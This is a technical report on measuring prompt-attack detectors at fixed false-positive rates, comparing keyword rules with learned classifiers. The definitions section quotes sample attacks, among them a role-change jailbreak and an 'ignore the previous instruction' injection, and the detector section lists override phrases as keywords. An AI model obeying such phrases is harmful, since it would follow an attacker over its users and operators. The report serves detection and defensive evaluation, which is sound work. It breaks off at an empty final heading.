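# Detecting prompt attacks at a fixed false-positive rate: keyword rules compared with learned classifiers

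## What detectors of prompt attacks do and how their errors are counted

A prompt attack is text meant to make a large language model break its rules or follow an attacker's instructions. The models behind chatbots, email assistants and coding tools receive the developer's instructions, the user's message and any web pages or documents fetched by the application as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from material to work on. Many operators therefore put a detector in front of the model. This second program estimates how suspicious the incoming text is and flags it if the estimate is high enough.

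Detectors make mistakes by missing attacks and by flagging harmless messages. An operator can nearly always reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other, so a count of only one kind is of little use in judging a detector.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation of a freely downloadable detector, uses "prompt attacks" as the common name for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

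A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a mild example from Microsoft's documentation for its detector, Prompt Shields, a user tells the model that from now on it is a chatbot named Yendys, which has no limitations.

A prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes an application that asks a model to summarise the Declaration of Independence. An attacker has added a sentence at the end of the text telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and output "Injected", and the model prints only that word. This example is harmless, but a similar sentence in an email could make an assistant send spam without its owner's approval. An injection is called direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the text arrives in outside material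 such as a document or web page.

Injections and jailbreaks overlap, but neither category contains the other, as Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK*. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, but it doesn't require bypassing the model's safety training. A role-play jailbreak sent to a model with no application around it is not an injection, because there are no instructions to override.

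Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, treats it as one form of prompt injection. In *PromptShield*, Jacob and colleagues keep the two apart and count any query without an injection as benign, even if it is malicious in some other way. The choice of definition changes the error counts. If a user types the Yendys message into a plain chatbot and a detector flags it, the flag is a correct detection under Meta's definition but a false alarm under the one in *PromptShield*. Two published error rates can therefore differ even when the detectors are identical.

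### Where a detector sits

Prompt Shields scans the user's input when it arrives and the output of tools the model uses when they return it. It should pass a question about the conclusions of yesterday's meeting and flag a document containing a hidden instruction to announce a security breach on the company blog. The operator decides whether a flagged request is blocked or only logged.

Either the application's developer or the model's provider can run the detector. Jacob and colleagues consider the provider's task harder, because the provider also handles a vast amount of ordinary chat, where injections are rare and every false alarm interrupts a user. Some detectors check the model's output as well as its input. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, regard such checks as a supplementary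 layer of defence. They warn that attackers can target the detector too, and that it may fail on the same attacks as the model it protects.

Other detectors assess whole conversations. An attacker can spread a request over many turns that each look harmless alone, and a filter that checks one message at a time may miss it. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that computes a single probability for the entire conversation. The same design can also rescore the conversation after every turn and raise an alarm the first time the score reaches the threshold.

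An error rate per message is not comparable to an error rate per conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of benign messages and its mistakes are independent of each other, it will raise at least one false alarm in almost 10% of benign ten-message conversations. The true figure may well be lower because the mistakes are probably not independent, since a person who asks about computer security once is likely to do it again. The examples below count conversations.

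Error counts also depend on how a dataset defines a jailbreak. Hu and colleagues note that some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak whenever the user attempts one, while others do so only if the model complies. Flagging a failed attempt therefore counts as a false positive under the second definition but not the first.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Before reaching a verdict, most detectors give each item a score, and a higher score means the item is more suspicious. In Meta's sample code, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a message that opens by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. These are easy cases, and a good deal of real text falls somewhere in between.

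A detector's score need not be a probability. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) uses hand-written rules that assign points, which give a score of 8.4 to a prompt instructing the model to drop all previous instructions and encode a secret word. Most of what follows depends only on the order of the scores.

The threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a decision. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) flag an item when its score is above the threshold, whereas Hu and colleagues also flag a score equal to it. This difference rarely matters when scores are finely graded, but it can matter a lot when a detector produces only a few distinct values, as a simple keyword count does.

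An invented test set contains 200 attack conversations and 1,000 benign ones. A detector with its threshold at 0.7 flags 160 of the attacks and 50 of the benign conversations.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Benign | 50 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Total | 210 | 990 | 1,200 |

All the usual measures are fractions of these counts.

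- The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 160 / 200 = 80%. Many papers call it recall or sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags: 50 / 1,000 = 5%.
- The true-negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is the share of benign items that it lets through: 950 / 1,000 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are attacks: 160 / 210, or about 76%.
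- The base rate is the share of all items that are attacks: 200 / 1,200, or about 17%.

The detector either flags a benign conversation or lets it through, so the 50 flagged and the 950 let through add up to 1,000. TNR therefore always equals 1 minus FPR, and a 95% TNR is the same result as a 5% FPR. Papers use both measures, and it is easy to misread one as the other. A TNR of 90% means twice as many false alarms as a TNR of 95%, although the two figures look close.

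TPR and FPR are each calculated from one class, so adding more benign conversations of the same kind to the test set would change neither. Precision is calculated from both classes, so it depends on the base rate of attacks in the test set as much as on the detector. The detector in the table has a precision of 76%, but if only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, its precision would be about 1.6% with the same TPR and FPR.

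### Why plain accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector gets right. In the table that is (160 + 950) / 1,200, or 92.5%. Accuracy gives a missed attack and a false alarm the same weight, and it depends heavily on the base rate.

When attacks are rare, accuracy can rank a detector that catches nothing above one that catches most attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, although its TPR is zero. The detector in the table catches four attacks out of five, but it would be only about 95% accurate on the same traffic because it wrongly flags 5% of the benign conversations.

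A test set with more attacks than benign items produces the opposite distortion. One of the test sets that Akinrele and Gowda use holds 109 attacks and 40 benign prompts, so flagging every prompt would be 73% accurate. Their simplest learned model, which looks only at words and pairs of words, averaged only 60% accuracy at the threshold they had selected for it. Yet with the FPR held at 5%, which flagging everything cannot achieve, the same model caught 62% of the attacks on average. Its low accuracy was largely due to the selected threshold. The 62% is a rough figure, because 5% of 40 benign prompts is only two.

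### Why one error rate has to stay fixed

Moving the threshold changes both error rates. The middle row below repeats the invented detector's results from the table of counts, and the other two rows show how it might perform at a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 200) | Benign flagged (of 1,000) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 160 | 50 | 80% | 5% |
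| 0.4 | 184 | 150 | 92% | 15% |

Each row is an operating point, which is one threshold together with the TPR and FPR it produces. The detector is the same in every row. The lower threshold in the last row raises the TPR, but it also produces fifteen times as many false alarms as the threshold in the first. If the threshold is below every score, any detector has a TPR and an FPR of 100%.

Suppose a rival product advertises a detection rate of 88%, but needs an FPR of 15% to reach it. It should be compared with the last row, where the detection rate is 92%, and not with the 80% achieved at a lower FPR. If its maker had given no FPR, a buyer could not judge the 88% at all. Two detectors can be compared when both run at the same FPR, each with whatever threshold gives that rate on its own scale. The result holds only for that FPR, since the detector that detects more attacks at 15% may detect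 fewer at 1%.

Comparisons in this field usually fix the FPR, though one could instead fix the TPR and compare false alarms. Fixing the FPR is practical because benign traffic usually far outweighs attacks, so the FPR largely determines how often a detector interrupts people. An operator can also set the FPR using benign conversations alone, by putting the threshold just above the scores of all but the chosen share of them.

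Jacob and colleagues make their main comparison at an FPR of 0.1%, where their detector caught 65.3% of the injections in their benchmark and PromptGuard, an earlier detector, caught 9.4%. Because the FPR is the same for both, a looser threshold can't explain the gap. The comparison is still not fair in every respect, because Jacob and colleagues had trained their detector on another part of the same benchmark, which presumably helped it.

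### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's TPR on the vertical axis against its FPR on the horizontal axis, with one operating point for every threshold. It runs from the lower left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the upper right, where it flags everything. A useful detector's curve climbs steeply at first because the highest scores belong mostly to attacks. Random scores give, on average, a straight diagonal line. The TPR at a fixed FPR is the height of the curve at that FPR.

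The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers) summarizes the whole graph in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, with ties counting as half. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign items score 0.4 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

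AUC needs no threshold and is a reasonable measure of how well a detector ranks items, but it gives equal weight to every part of the FPR range, including rates above 50%, at which nobody would run a detector on live traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks and found that a detector with a high AUC sometimes caught few attacks of a family at a low FPR. They recommend keeping AUC as a complement to the TPR at a stated FPR.

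AUC can even rank two detectors in the wrong order. Akinrele and Gowda tested their models on 384 harmful prompts and 384 ordinary instructions from sources they had kept out of training. The word-based model had an AUC of 0.67. A hybrid, which used a model of the prompt's meaning and passed uncertain cases to a fallback, had an AUC of 0.72. At an FPR of 5%, however, the word-based model caught 28% of the harmful prompts and the hybrid caught 19%. The word-based model also caught more at 1% and 10%. The hybrid did better only at higher FPRs, which an operator would hardly accept.

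### The two detectors under comparison

Keyword rules and learned classifiers compute the score differently, but every later step, from applying the threshold to filling in the table of counts, is the same for both.

A keyword heuristic is a fixed list of words or patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions", and its score is the number of matches or their weighted sum. A person writes the list and picks any weights, so anyone can trace a score back to the phrases that produced it.

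A multi-feature classifier learns from labelled examples how to combine several measurements of a conversation into one score. The measurements might include the words in the conversation, its length and a representation of its meaning. A common and simple version is logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the conversation is an attack.

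## Computing the detection rate at 90% and 95% true-negative rates

To compute the detection rate at a 95% true-negative rate (TNR), the evaluator scores every benign conversation, sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, and calculates the share of attacks that score above it. For a 90% TNR, the threshold is the 90th percentile.

With 200 benign conversations, a 95% TNR allows ten false positives and a 90% TNR allows twenty. The threshold therefore goes between the tenth and eleventh highest benign scores for 95%, and between the twentieth and twenty-first for 90%. This requires the two neighbouring scores to differ, but a keyword count takes so few values that they are often equal.

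### A keyword count that misses both targets

An invented test set has 200 benign conversations and 100 attacks. The table shows how many conversations of each kind contain a given number of keyword hits. The last two columns give the operating point from flagging every conversation with at least that many hits.

| Hits | Benign | Attacks | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 176 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
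| 1 | 16 | 35 | 12% | 60% |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 4% | 25% |
| 3 or more | 2 | 10 | 1% | 10% |

No threshold gives an FPR of 5% or 10%. Sixteen benign conversations have exactly one hit, and any threshold flags either all of them or none, so the FPR jumps from 4% to 12%.

A statistics program will still return a percentile. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 180th and 190th benign scores are both 1, so the 90th and 95th percentiles are both one hit. The result then depends on the comparison sign. Flagging scores above 1 gives an FPR of 4% and a TPR of 25%, while flagging scores of 1 or more gives an FPR of 12% and a TPR of 60%. A careless evaluator using the second rule will report a detection rate of 60% at a 95% TNR when the TNR was really 88%. Counting the flagged benign conversations after setting the threshold reveals the mistake.

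One legitimate way to handle the gap is to use the nearest stricter threshold, which means reading "95% TNR" as "at least 95%". Jacob and colleagues did this when they tightened PromptGuard's threshold to lower its FPR from 2.9% to at most 1%, which cut its TPR from 22.8% to 12.8%. For the keyword count, the nearest stricter threshold is two hits at both targets, so the TPR is 25% in each case. With this convention, the reported TPR is never higher than a fixed threshold can achieve on the test set. However, it wastes part of the false-positive allowance, since at a 90% TNR the operator has accepted twenty false positives and the keyword count produces only eight.

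The other common convention is linear interpolation. It joins neighbouring operating points with a straight line and reads off the height of the line at the target. Between two hits and one hit the FPR rises by 8 percentage points and the TPR by 35, so

- TPR at 5% FPR = 25% + (5 − 4)/8 × 35% ≈ 29%
- TPR at 10% FPR = 25% + (10 − 4)/8 × 35% ≈ 51%

The detection rates from the two conventions differ by about four percentage points at a 95% TNR. At a 90% TNR, the interpolated rate is twice the other for the same detector and data.

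### What an interpolated rate describes

The interpolated figures describe a detector that flags some tied conversations at random. It flags every conversation with two or more hits, and flags each conversation with exactly one hit with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1 in 8, the detector flags on average two benign conversations beyond the eight already flagged, for a total of 10, and the TPR rises to 29%. If it is 3 in 4, the detector flags on average twelve beyond those eight, for a total of 20, and the TPR rises to 51%.

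Someone could build such a detector, but few operators would want it, because the same message might pass one time and be flagged the next. An attacker could also resend a slightly altered message and might get a different result. Even at the 3-in-4 setting, a one-hit attack has a better than even chance of getting through at least once in three tries. Interpolated rates are acceptable for describing how well a score separates the two classes, but an operator who plans to run a fixed threshold should use the rates at the thresholds that exist.

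The AUC depends on the same assumption, because counting ties as half is equivalent to joining the operating points with straight lines. The keyword count in the example has an AUC of 0.74. Nearly 95% of that area lies under the line between the one-hit and zero-hit thresholds, where the FPR rises from 12% to 100%. The heuristic could reach the points along that line only by randomly flagging conversations that contain no keyword.

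### A classifier with finely graded scores

Suppose a classifier scores the same 300 conversations to many decimal places. Its tenth and eleventh highest benign scores are 0.64 and 0.61, so a threshold of 0.62 flags exactly ten benign conversations, an FPR of 5%, and catches 58 attacks. Its twentieth and twenty-first highest benign scores are 0.47 and 0.45, so a threshold of 0.46 gives an FPR of exactly 10% and catches 70 attacks, with no interpolation needed at either rate.

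The convention chosen for the keyword count therefore determines how large the classifier's lead appears.

| | TPR at 95% TNR | TPR at 90% TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 58% | 70% |
| Keyword count, nearest stricter threshold | 25% | 25% |
| Keyword count, linear interpolation | 29% | 51% |

At a 90% true-negative rate, the classifier's detection rate is 45 percentage points higher than the keyword count's under one convention and 19 points higher under the other. The 45-point gap is partly because the classifier produces all twenty of the permitted false positives, while the keyword count produces only eight.

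An evaluator can avoid the problem, without any assumption about ties, by matching the classifier's false positives to the keyword count's. The keyword count produces 8 false positives at a threshold of two hits and 24 at a threshold of one, so the evaluator sets the classifier's threshold to produce 8 and then 24. If the classifier catches 55 attacks at the first setting and 73 at the second, the fair comparisons are 55% for the classifier against 25% for the keyword count at an FPR of 4%, and 73% against 60% at 12%.

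The same approach works for a detector that has no adjustable threshold. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations with a judge, a second language model prompted for a verdict. Across four wordings of the prompt, the judge's TPR on indirect injections ranged from 11%, at an FPR of 1.4%, to 93%, at an FPR of 18.9%. Fomin chose the strongest wording fit for deployment, which had an FPR of 3.5%, and set the classifier to the same rate. At that rate, the classifier caught 68.2% of the indirect injections and the judge caught 46.0%.

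Learned detectors can have coarse scores too. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) describe a detector that compares a model's internal state with stored examples. Its score is the share of malicious examples among the nearest neighbours, averaged over several layers of the model, so the number of neighbours limits how many values the score can take. For one of the models they tried, no threshold for text inputs kept the FPR within their limit of 0.1%. The likely reason is that more than one in a thousand benign texts had the highest possible score, so any stricter threshold would flag nothing.

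Rounding can also create ties. If a program stores scores to two decimal places, a benign conversation at 0.996 and an attack at 0.9999 both become 1.00, which removes the distinctions that matter at a low FPR. The evaluator should keep the scores at full precision.

### How precisely 200 benign conversations fix the rate

Ten false positives in 200 benign conversations give an observed FPR of 5%, but the same threshold might produce six or fifteen on another 200 from the same source. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the count, which here is 2.4% to 9.0%. The lower limit is the rate at which ten or more false positives would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which ten or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

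This calculation normally assumes a threshold fixed in advance, but here the evaluator chose the threshold to get ten false positives. The range still holds if the scores have no ties. A threshold anywhere between the tenth and eleventh highest of 200 benign scores will have a true FPR between 2.4% and 9.0% in at least 95% of such samples.

The interval narrows slowly as the benign set grows.

| Benign conversations | False positives at 5% | 95% interval for the true FPR |
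|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 4.4% to 5.6% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many conversations. Two hundred conversations are enough to tell a detector with an FPR near 5% from one near 20%, but too few to establish that a threshold will keep the FPR to 5% in use.

A false-positive count of zero also needs a confidence interval. Azov and colleagues observed no false positives among 460 benign images in some of their tests, but they report that the true FPR could still be as high as 0.80%, eight times their target limit of 0.1%.

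All these intervals account only for random sampling variation within one source. They also assume that the conversations are independent, which fails when several come from the same user or template. The effective sample size is then smaller than the number of conversations, and the interval is too narrow.

### Intervals for the detection rate itself

The TPR has its own sampling error, which depends on the number of attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had only 84 malicious posts of one type in *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark of injections against web-browsing agents. Their best text detector caught 61% of these, and they put the 95% interval at about 50% to 71%.

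A TPR at a fixed TNR has a second source of error, because the benign sample determines the threshold. If the sample happens to include a few unusual benign conversations, the threshold rises and the TPR falls, even though the attacks are the same. An interval calculated from the attacks alone does not include this error.

The bootstrap accounts for both by drawing new test sets from the original one, which stands in for the source it came from. For the invented example, one round goes as follows.

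1. Draw 200 conversations at random from the 200 benign ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 100 from the 100 attacks in the same way.
3. Set the threshold again on the new benign sample, and count the new attacks above it.

After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the TPRs form the interval. Liu (2026) also draws from each class separately, using 1,000 rounds, in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, an evaluation of fifteen injection detectors. To estimate the share of an agent's tasks that a detector interrupts, Liu draws whole tasks instead of single messages. Drawing whole groups also suits conversations that come in groups, such as several written from one template.

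With finely graded scores, an approximate formula shows how much each class contributes:

variance of TPR ≈ TPR × (1 − TPR) / attacks + slope² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / benign items

The slope is the steepness of the ROC curve at the operating point. For the invented classifier at a 95% TNR, the TPR is 58%. Suppose that near this point each extra percentage point of FPR adds three percentage points of TPR, so the slope is 3. The first term, from the attack sample, is then about 0.0024, and the second, from the benign sample, is about 0.0021. The 95% interval would extend about 10 percentage points either side of 58% with the first term alone, and extends about 13 with both. The ROC curve is often steepest at very low FPRs, so the benign sample can easily become the larger source of error there.

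The formula fails for the keyword count because its TPR changes in jumps. In nearly one in five resamples, the two-hit threshold flags more than the ten benign conversations permitted at a 95% TNR. The nearest-stricter rule then raises the threshold to three hits, and the TPR drops from about 25% to about 10%. At a 90% TNR, a one-hit threshold produces no more than the twenty permitted false positives in more than one in five resamples, and the TPR rises to about 60%. A single interval from below 20% to above 60% would describe these jumps badly, so it is clearer to report the fixed operating points, each with its own exact intervals.

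When two detectors run on the same conversations, each round should use the same resample for both and record the difference between their TPRs. Difficult conversations tend to lower both TPRs, so the difference usually varies less than two separate intervals would suggest. Detectors with fixed thresholds can also be compared with McNemar's exact test, which uses only the items that one detector gets right and the other gets wrong. Azov and colleagues used this test but lacked item-by-item results for both detectors, so they had to assume the overlap in errors that would make a difference hardest to detect. Saving both detectors' scores for every item makes this assumption unnecessary.

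### Two false positives in forty prompts

Sampling error is especially large in Akinrele and Gowda's test set, which has only 40 benign prompts. An FPR of 5% allows two false positives. An FPR of 1% would allow 0.4, which the nearest-stricter rule rounds down to zero. The threshold then has to lie above the highest-scoring benign prompt, so a single unusual benign prompt can determine the reported TPR.

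They repeated the experiment on three random splits of the data, and the results varied widely. At an FPR of 5%, the word-based model's TPR averaged 62%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. At an FPR of 1%, it averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. One hybrid model's TPR averaged 45% at an FPR of 5%, with a standard deviation of 41 points.

The small benign sample probably explains much of this variation, but not all, because each split also gave the models different training data. The word-based model's TPR at 5% still varied on two larger test sets that stayed the same in every run, with standard deviations of 3 and 10 percentage points. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

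Bootstrapping the 40 prompts would not make the estimate at a 1% false-positive rate reliable; that would require more benign prompts. A resample can't contain a benign score higher than the highest one observed, so bootstrapping can't account for unusual benign prompts that the sample missed.

### Thresholds from the test set and thresholds fixed beforehand

The procedure described so far sets the threshold using the benign conversations in the test set, so the measured FPR matches the target by construction. An operator must set the threshold before the traffic arrives, so the FPR on that traffic may be higher or lower than the target.

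Choosing the threshold on the test set therefore makes detectors look better than they would be in use, as Liu, who does this for an FPR of 1%, acknowledges. Detectors whose benign scores are stable across datasets gain little from this, but those whose scores shift gain more because a new threshold for each dataset compensates for their main weakness.

The alternative is to choose the threshold on separate benign data, freeze it, and then measure both the FPR and the TPR on the test set. Azov and colleagues did this, choosing thresholds that kept the FPR at or below 0.1% on validation data. On the test set, the FPR was 0.5% for one version of their detector on text, 6% for another version on text, and 11% for the first version on images. The validation data for text contained more than 14,000 benign items, so sampling error would be unlikely to push a rate of 0.1% above 0.2%. The benign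 texts in the two sets came from different sources, which is the more plausible cause.

Detectors compared at frozen thresholds no longer have the same FPR. Azov and colleagues chose the threshold for a rival detector, PIShield, by the same rule. On the test set, PIShield missed hardly any text attacks but flagged every benign text.

Comparing TPRs at a default threshold has the same flaw. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares a standard probe with one trained by a new method. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The new probe gave lower scores overall in applications it was not trained on. At the default threshold, it flagged 58% of plain-text attacks, against 95% for the standard probe. Yet it was better at ranking attacks above otherwise identical clean text, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78. The gap in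 TPR at the default threshold mostly reflected the new probe's lower scores overall.

An evaluator who wants to know which of two scores better separates attacks from benign conversations can set each score's threshold on the test set, so that both have the same FPR. To find out how a detector will perform after installation, the evaluator has to fix the threshold on separate benign data and report the resulting test-set FPR along with the TPR. If there are enough benign conversations to split into two sets, it makes sense to do both.

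### Two ROC curves that cross

Akinrele and Gowda tested a word-based model and a hybrid, and the one with the higher AUC had the lower TPR at a 5% FPR. This can happen only if the two ROC curves cross. The table gives points on the ROC curves of two more invented detectors, A and B. Each curve is a straight line between neighboring points.

| FPR | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
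| 5% | 60% | 30% |
| 10% | 63% | 50% |
| 20% | 68% | 85% |
| 50% | 82% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The AUC is 0.79 for A and 0.85 for B, but A catches twice as many attacks as B at a 95% TNR and still catches more at 90%. The ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 14%, and B's higher AUC comes entirely from the range above that.

Curves like these can arise naturally. Detector A might catch nearly every attack in one common family and almost none of the others. Its curve then rises steeply and flattens out. Detector B might score nearly all attacks fairly high, but score some benign conversations, perhaps those about computer security, even higher. Its curve rises slowly at first because those conversations use up the first permitted false positives.

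A change to a single detector can have the same effect. Liu found that passing the user's request to one detector raised its AUC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its TPR at a 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%.

### The reverse measure

Some papers instead report the TNR at a 95% TPR or, equivalently, the FPR at a 95% TPR. These measures are common in research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. They are easily confused with the TPR at a 95% TNR, but they can describe a very different part of the curve.

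If attacks are the positive class, measuring at a 95% TPR means lowering the threshold until the detector catches 95 of every 100 attacks, then counting the benign conversations that still pass. Detector B reaches a 95% TPR at an FPR of 50%, so its TNR is 50%. Detector A reaches it only at an FPR of about 86%, so its TNR is about 14%. B is far better by this measure, although A caught twice as many attacks at a 95% TNR. The measure is nearly useless for the keyword count because 40 of the 100 attacks contain no keyword. The only threshold that catches 95% of the attacks is zero hits, which flags every conversation.

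Papers on out-of-distribution detection often treat normal inputs as the positive class. In those papers, a "95% TPR" means that 95% of normal inputs pass, and the "TNR" is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector rejects. If benign conversations are the normal inputs and attacks are the abnormal ones, their TNR at a 95% TPR is what this report calls the TPR at a 95% TNR. Readers can tell which convention a paper uses only from its definition of the positive class.

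### What a report has to state

Readers can't check or repeat a figure such as "58% at 95% TNR" unless the report gives the number of benign items and of attacks, where each came from, and whether an item is a message or a whole conversation. The report should also give the threshold, whether it came from the test set or from separate benign data, and the rule for ties, including whether a score equal to the threshold counts as flagged. It should include the number of false positives observed and an interval, with the method used to compute it.

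An adequate entry for the keyword count would read roughly as follows. Flagging conversations with two or more hits produced 8 false positives among 200 benign conversations, an FPR of 4.0% (exact 95% interval 1.7% to 7.7%), and caught 25 of 100 attacks, a TPR of 25% (17% to 35%). Two hits is the lowest threshold that meets both the 90% and 95% TNR targets, and it was chosen using the test set. A threshold of one hit had an FPR of 12% and a TPR of 60%.

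## Choosing how many false alarms to allow

An operator can compare two detectors at any shared false-positive rate, but still has to choose which rate to allow. That choice depends on what fraction of flagged prompts would be real attacks, and therefore on how rare attacks are.

### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate. Among N conversations there are bN attacks, of which the detector flags TPR × bN. The other (1 − b)N conversations are benign, and the detector wrongly flags FPR × (1 − b)N of them. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

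precision = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. A million conversations then contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 benign conversations.

| Operating point | Attacks flagged | Benign flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% TPR at 5% FPR | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 90% TPR at 10% FPR | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 50% TPR at 0.1% FPR | 500 | 999 | 33% |

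Going from the first row to the second catches another 100 attacks at the price of another 49,950 false alarms.

The formula is easier to reason about as a ratio:

true flags / false flags = (TPR / FPR) × (b / (1 − b))

In the first row, TPR / FPR is 16 and b / (1 − b) is 1/999, so there is one true flag for about every 62 false ones. Raising the TPR from 80% to 100% would improve this ratio by only a quarter. Lowering the FPR can improve it far more. The third row detects three eighths fewer attacks than the first, but its ratio is about thirty times better.

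The base rate matters just as much. The detector in the first row would have a precision of 64% if one conversation in ten were an attack, but only 0.16% if one in 10,000 were. Even a flag with low precision can be useful if the next step takes little time or effort. At one attack in 1,000, a conversation this detector flags is about sixteen times as likely to be an attack as the average conversation.

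### The argument in intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produces a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million.

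Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same FPR, a detector with a TPR of 70% still has 58% real alarms. If the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

Axelsson considered a site with one security officer, who he believed would soon learn to ignore the alarms if most of them were false. He left the question of how many false alarms an officer would tolerate to future work. He also assumed the base rate. The formula holds regardless, but the requirement of 1 in 100,000 depends on both assumptions. It also applies to log records, so a rate per message or per conversation needs its own calculation.

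### Screening every message

If a detector screens n benign messages in a conversation with a false-positive rate of p per message, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten messages at 5%, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the per-conversation rate at 5%, the operator would need a per-message rate of about 0.5%.

Long documents raise the same problem. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) considers a detector that scores a document in short windows and flags it if any window exceeds the threshold. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a false-positive rate of 1% per window would become 98% per document.

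Errors within a conversation are not independent, because its messages usually concern one subject. Some detectors also score each message together with the earlier ones, so one odd phrase can keep the score high for the rest of the conversation. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer conversations. If the detector always flagged either all ten messages or none, the rate per conversation would be 5%, the same as the rate per message. The true rate per conversation will normally be between 5% and 40%.

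Liu measured the effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, using 339 benign tool outputs from 97 tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs and interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of the outputs but interrupted only 53.6% of the tasks. If errors were independent and every task had the same number of outputs, the detectors would have interrupted about 71% and 74% of the tasks, respectively. Unequal task lengths would lower both figures somewhat, but they can't explain why Prompt Guard 1 interrupted fewer tasks despite raising more false alarms. Its false alarms must have clustered more within the same tasks. Detectors differ in this way, so it is safer to count false alarms per conversation than to calculate them from the rate per message.

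### PromptShield and the case for 1% or less

In 2025, Jacob and colleagues argued for very low false-positive rates in detecting prompt attacks. They applied the base-rate argument to model providers, and doubted that any provider would want a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use. Earlier papers had mostly reported AUC instead of how many attacks a detector catches at a false-positive rate a provider could accept.

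They built a benchmark from public datasets to measure those rates. The benign items in the evaluation set include chatbot conversations, instructions with accompanying text, and programming problems. Most of the injections add a new task to an application's data, sometimes after a fake answer to the original task or a phrase such as "Oh, never mind". The training set uses different datasets and linking phrases, so a detector trained on it can't succeed by memorising the phrases.

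The evaluation used about 24,000 items. The table gives results for the paper's own detector, built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, and for two earlier ones. The last column gives the precision of the paper's detector, calculated with the precision formula and again assuming one attack in 1,000.

| FPR | PromptShield TPR | InjecGuard TPR | PromptGuard TPR | PromptShield precision |
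|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 16.3% | 12.4% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 6.6% | 9.4% | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 49% |

At an FPR of 1%, ten out of eleven of the PromptShield detector's flags would be false on such traffic, even though the detector looks nearly ready for use at that rate. Reducing false alarms until half of the flags are real attacks would also lose half of the detections.

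Rates this low also depend on the kind of benign text. Jacob and colleagues trained a second version without chatbot conversations and set both versions to an FPR of 0.05% on application data. The full version then had an FPR of 0.06% on chatbot conversations, while the second version had an FPR of 0.32%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The other detectors in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and Jacob and colleagues set all the thresholds on the evaluation data, which they later said they should have avoided. The practice of reporting detection at a low, stated FPR has lasted.

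### Rates in recent use

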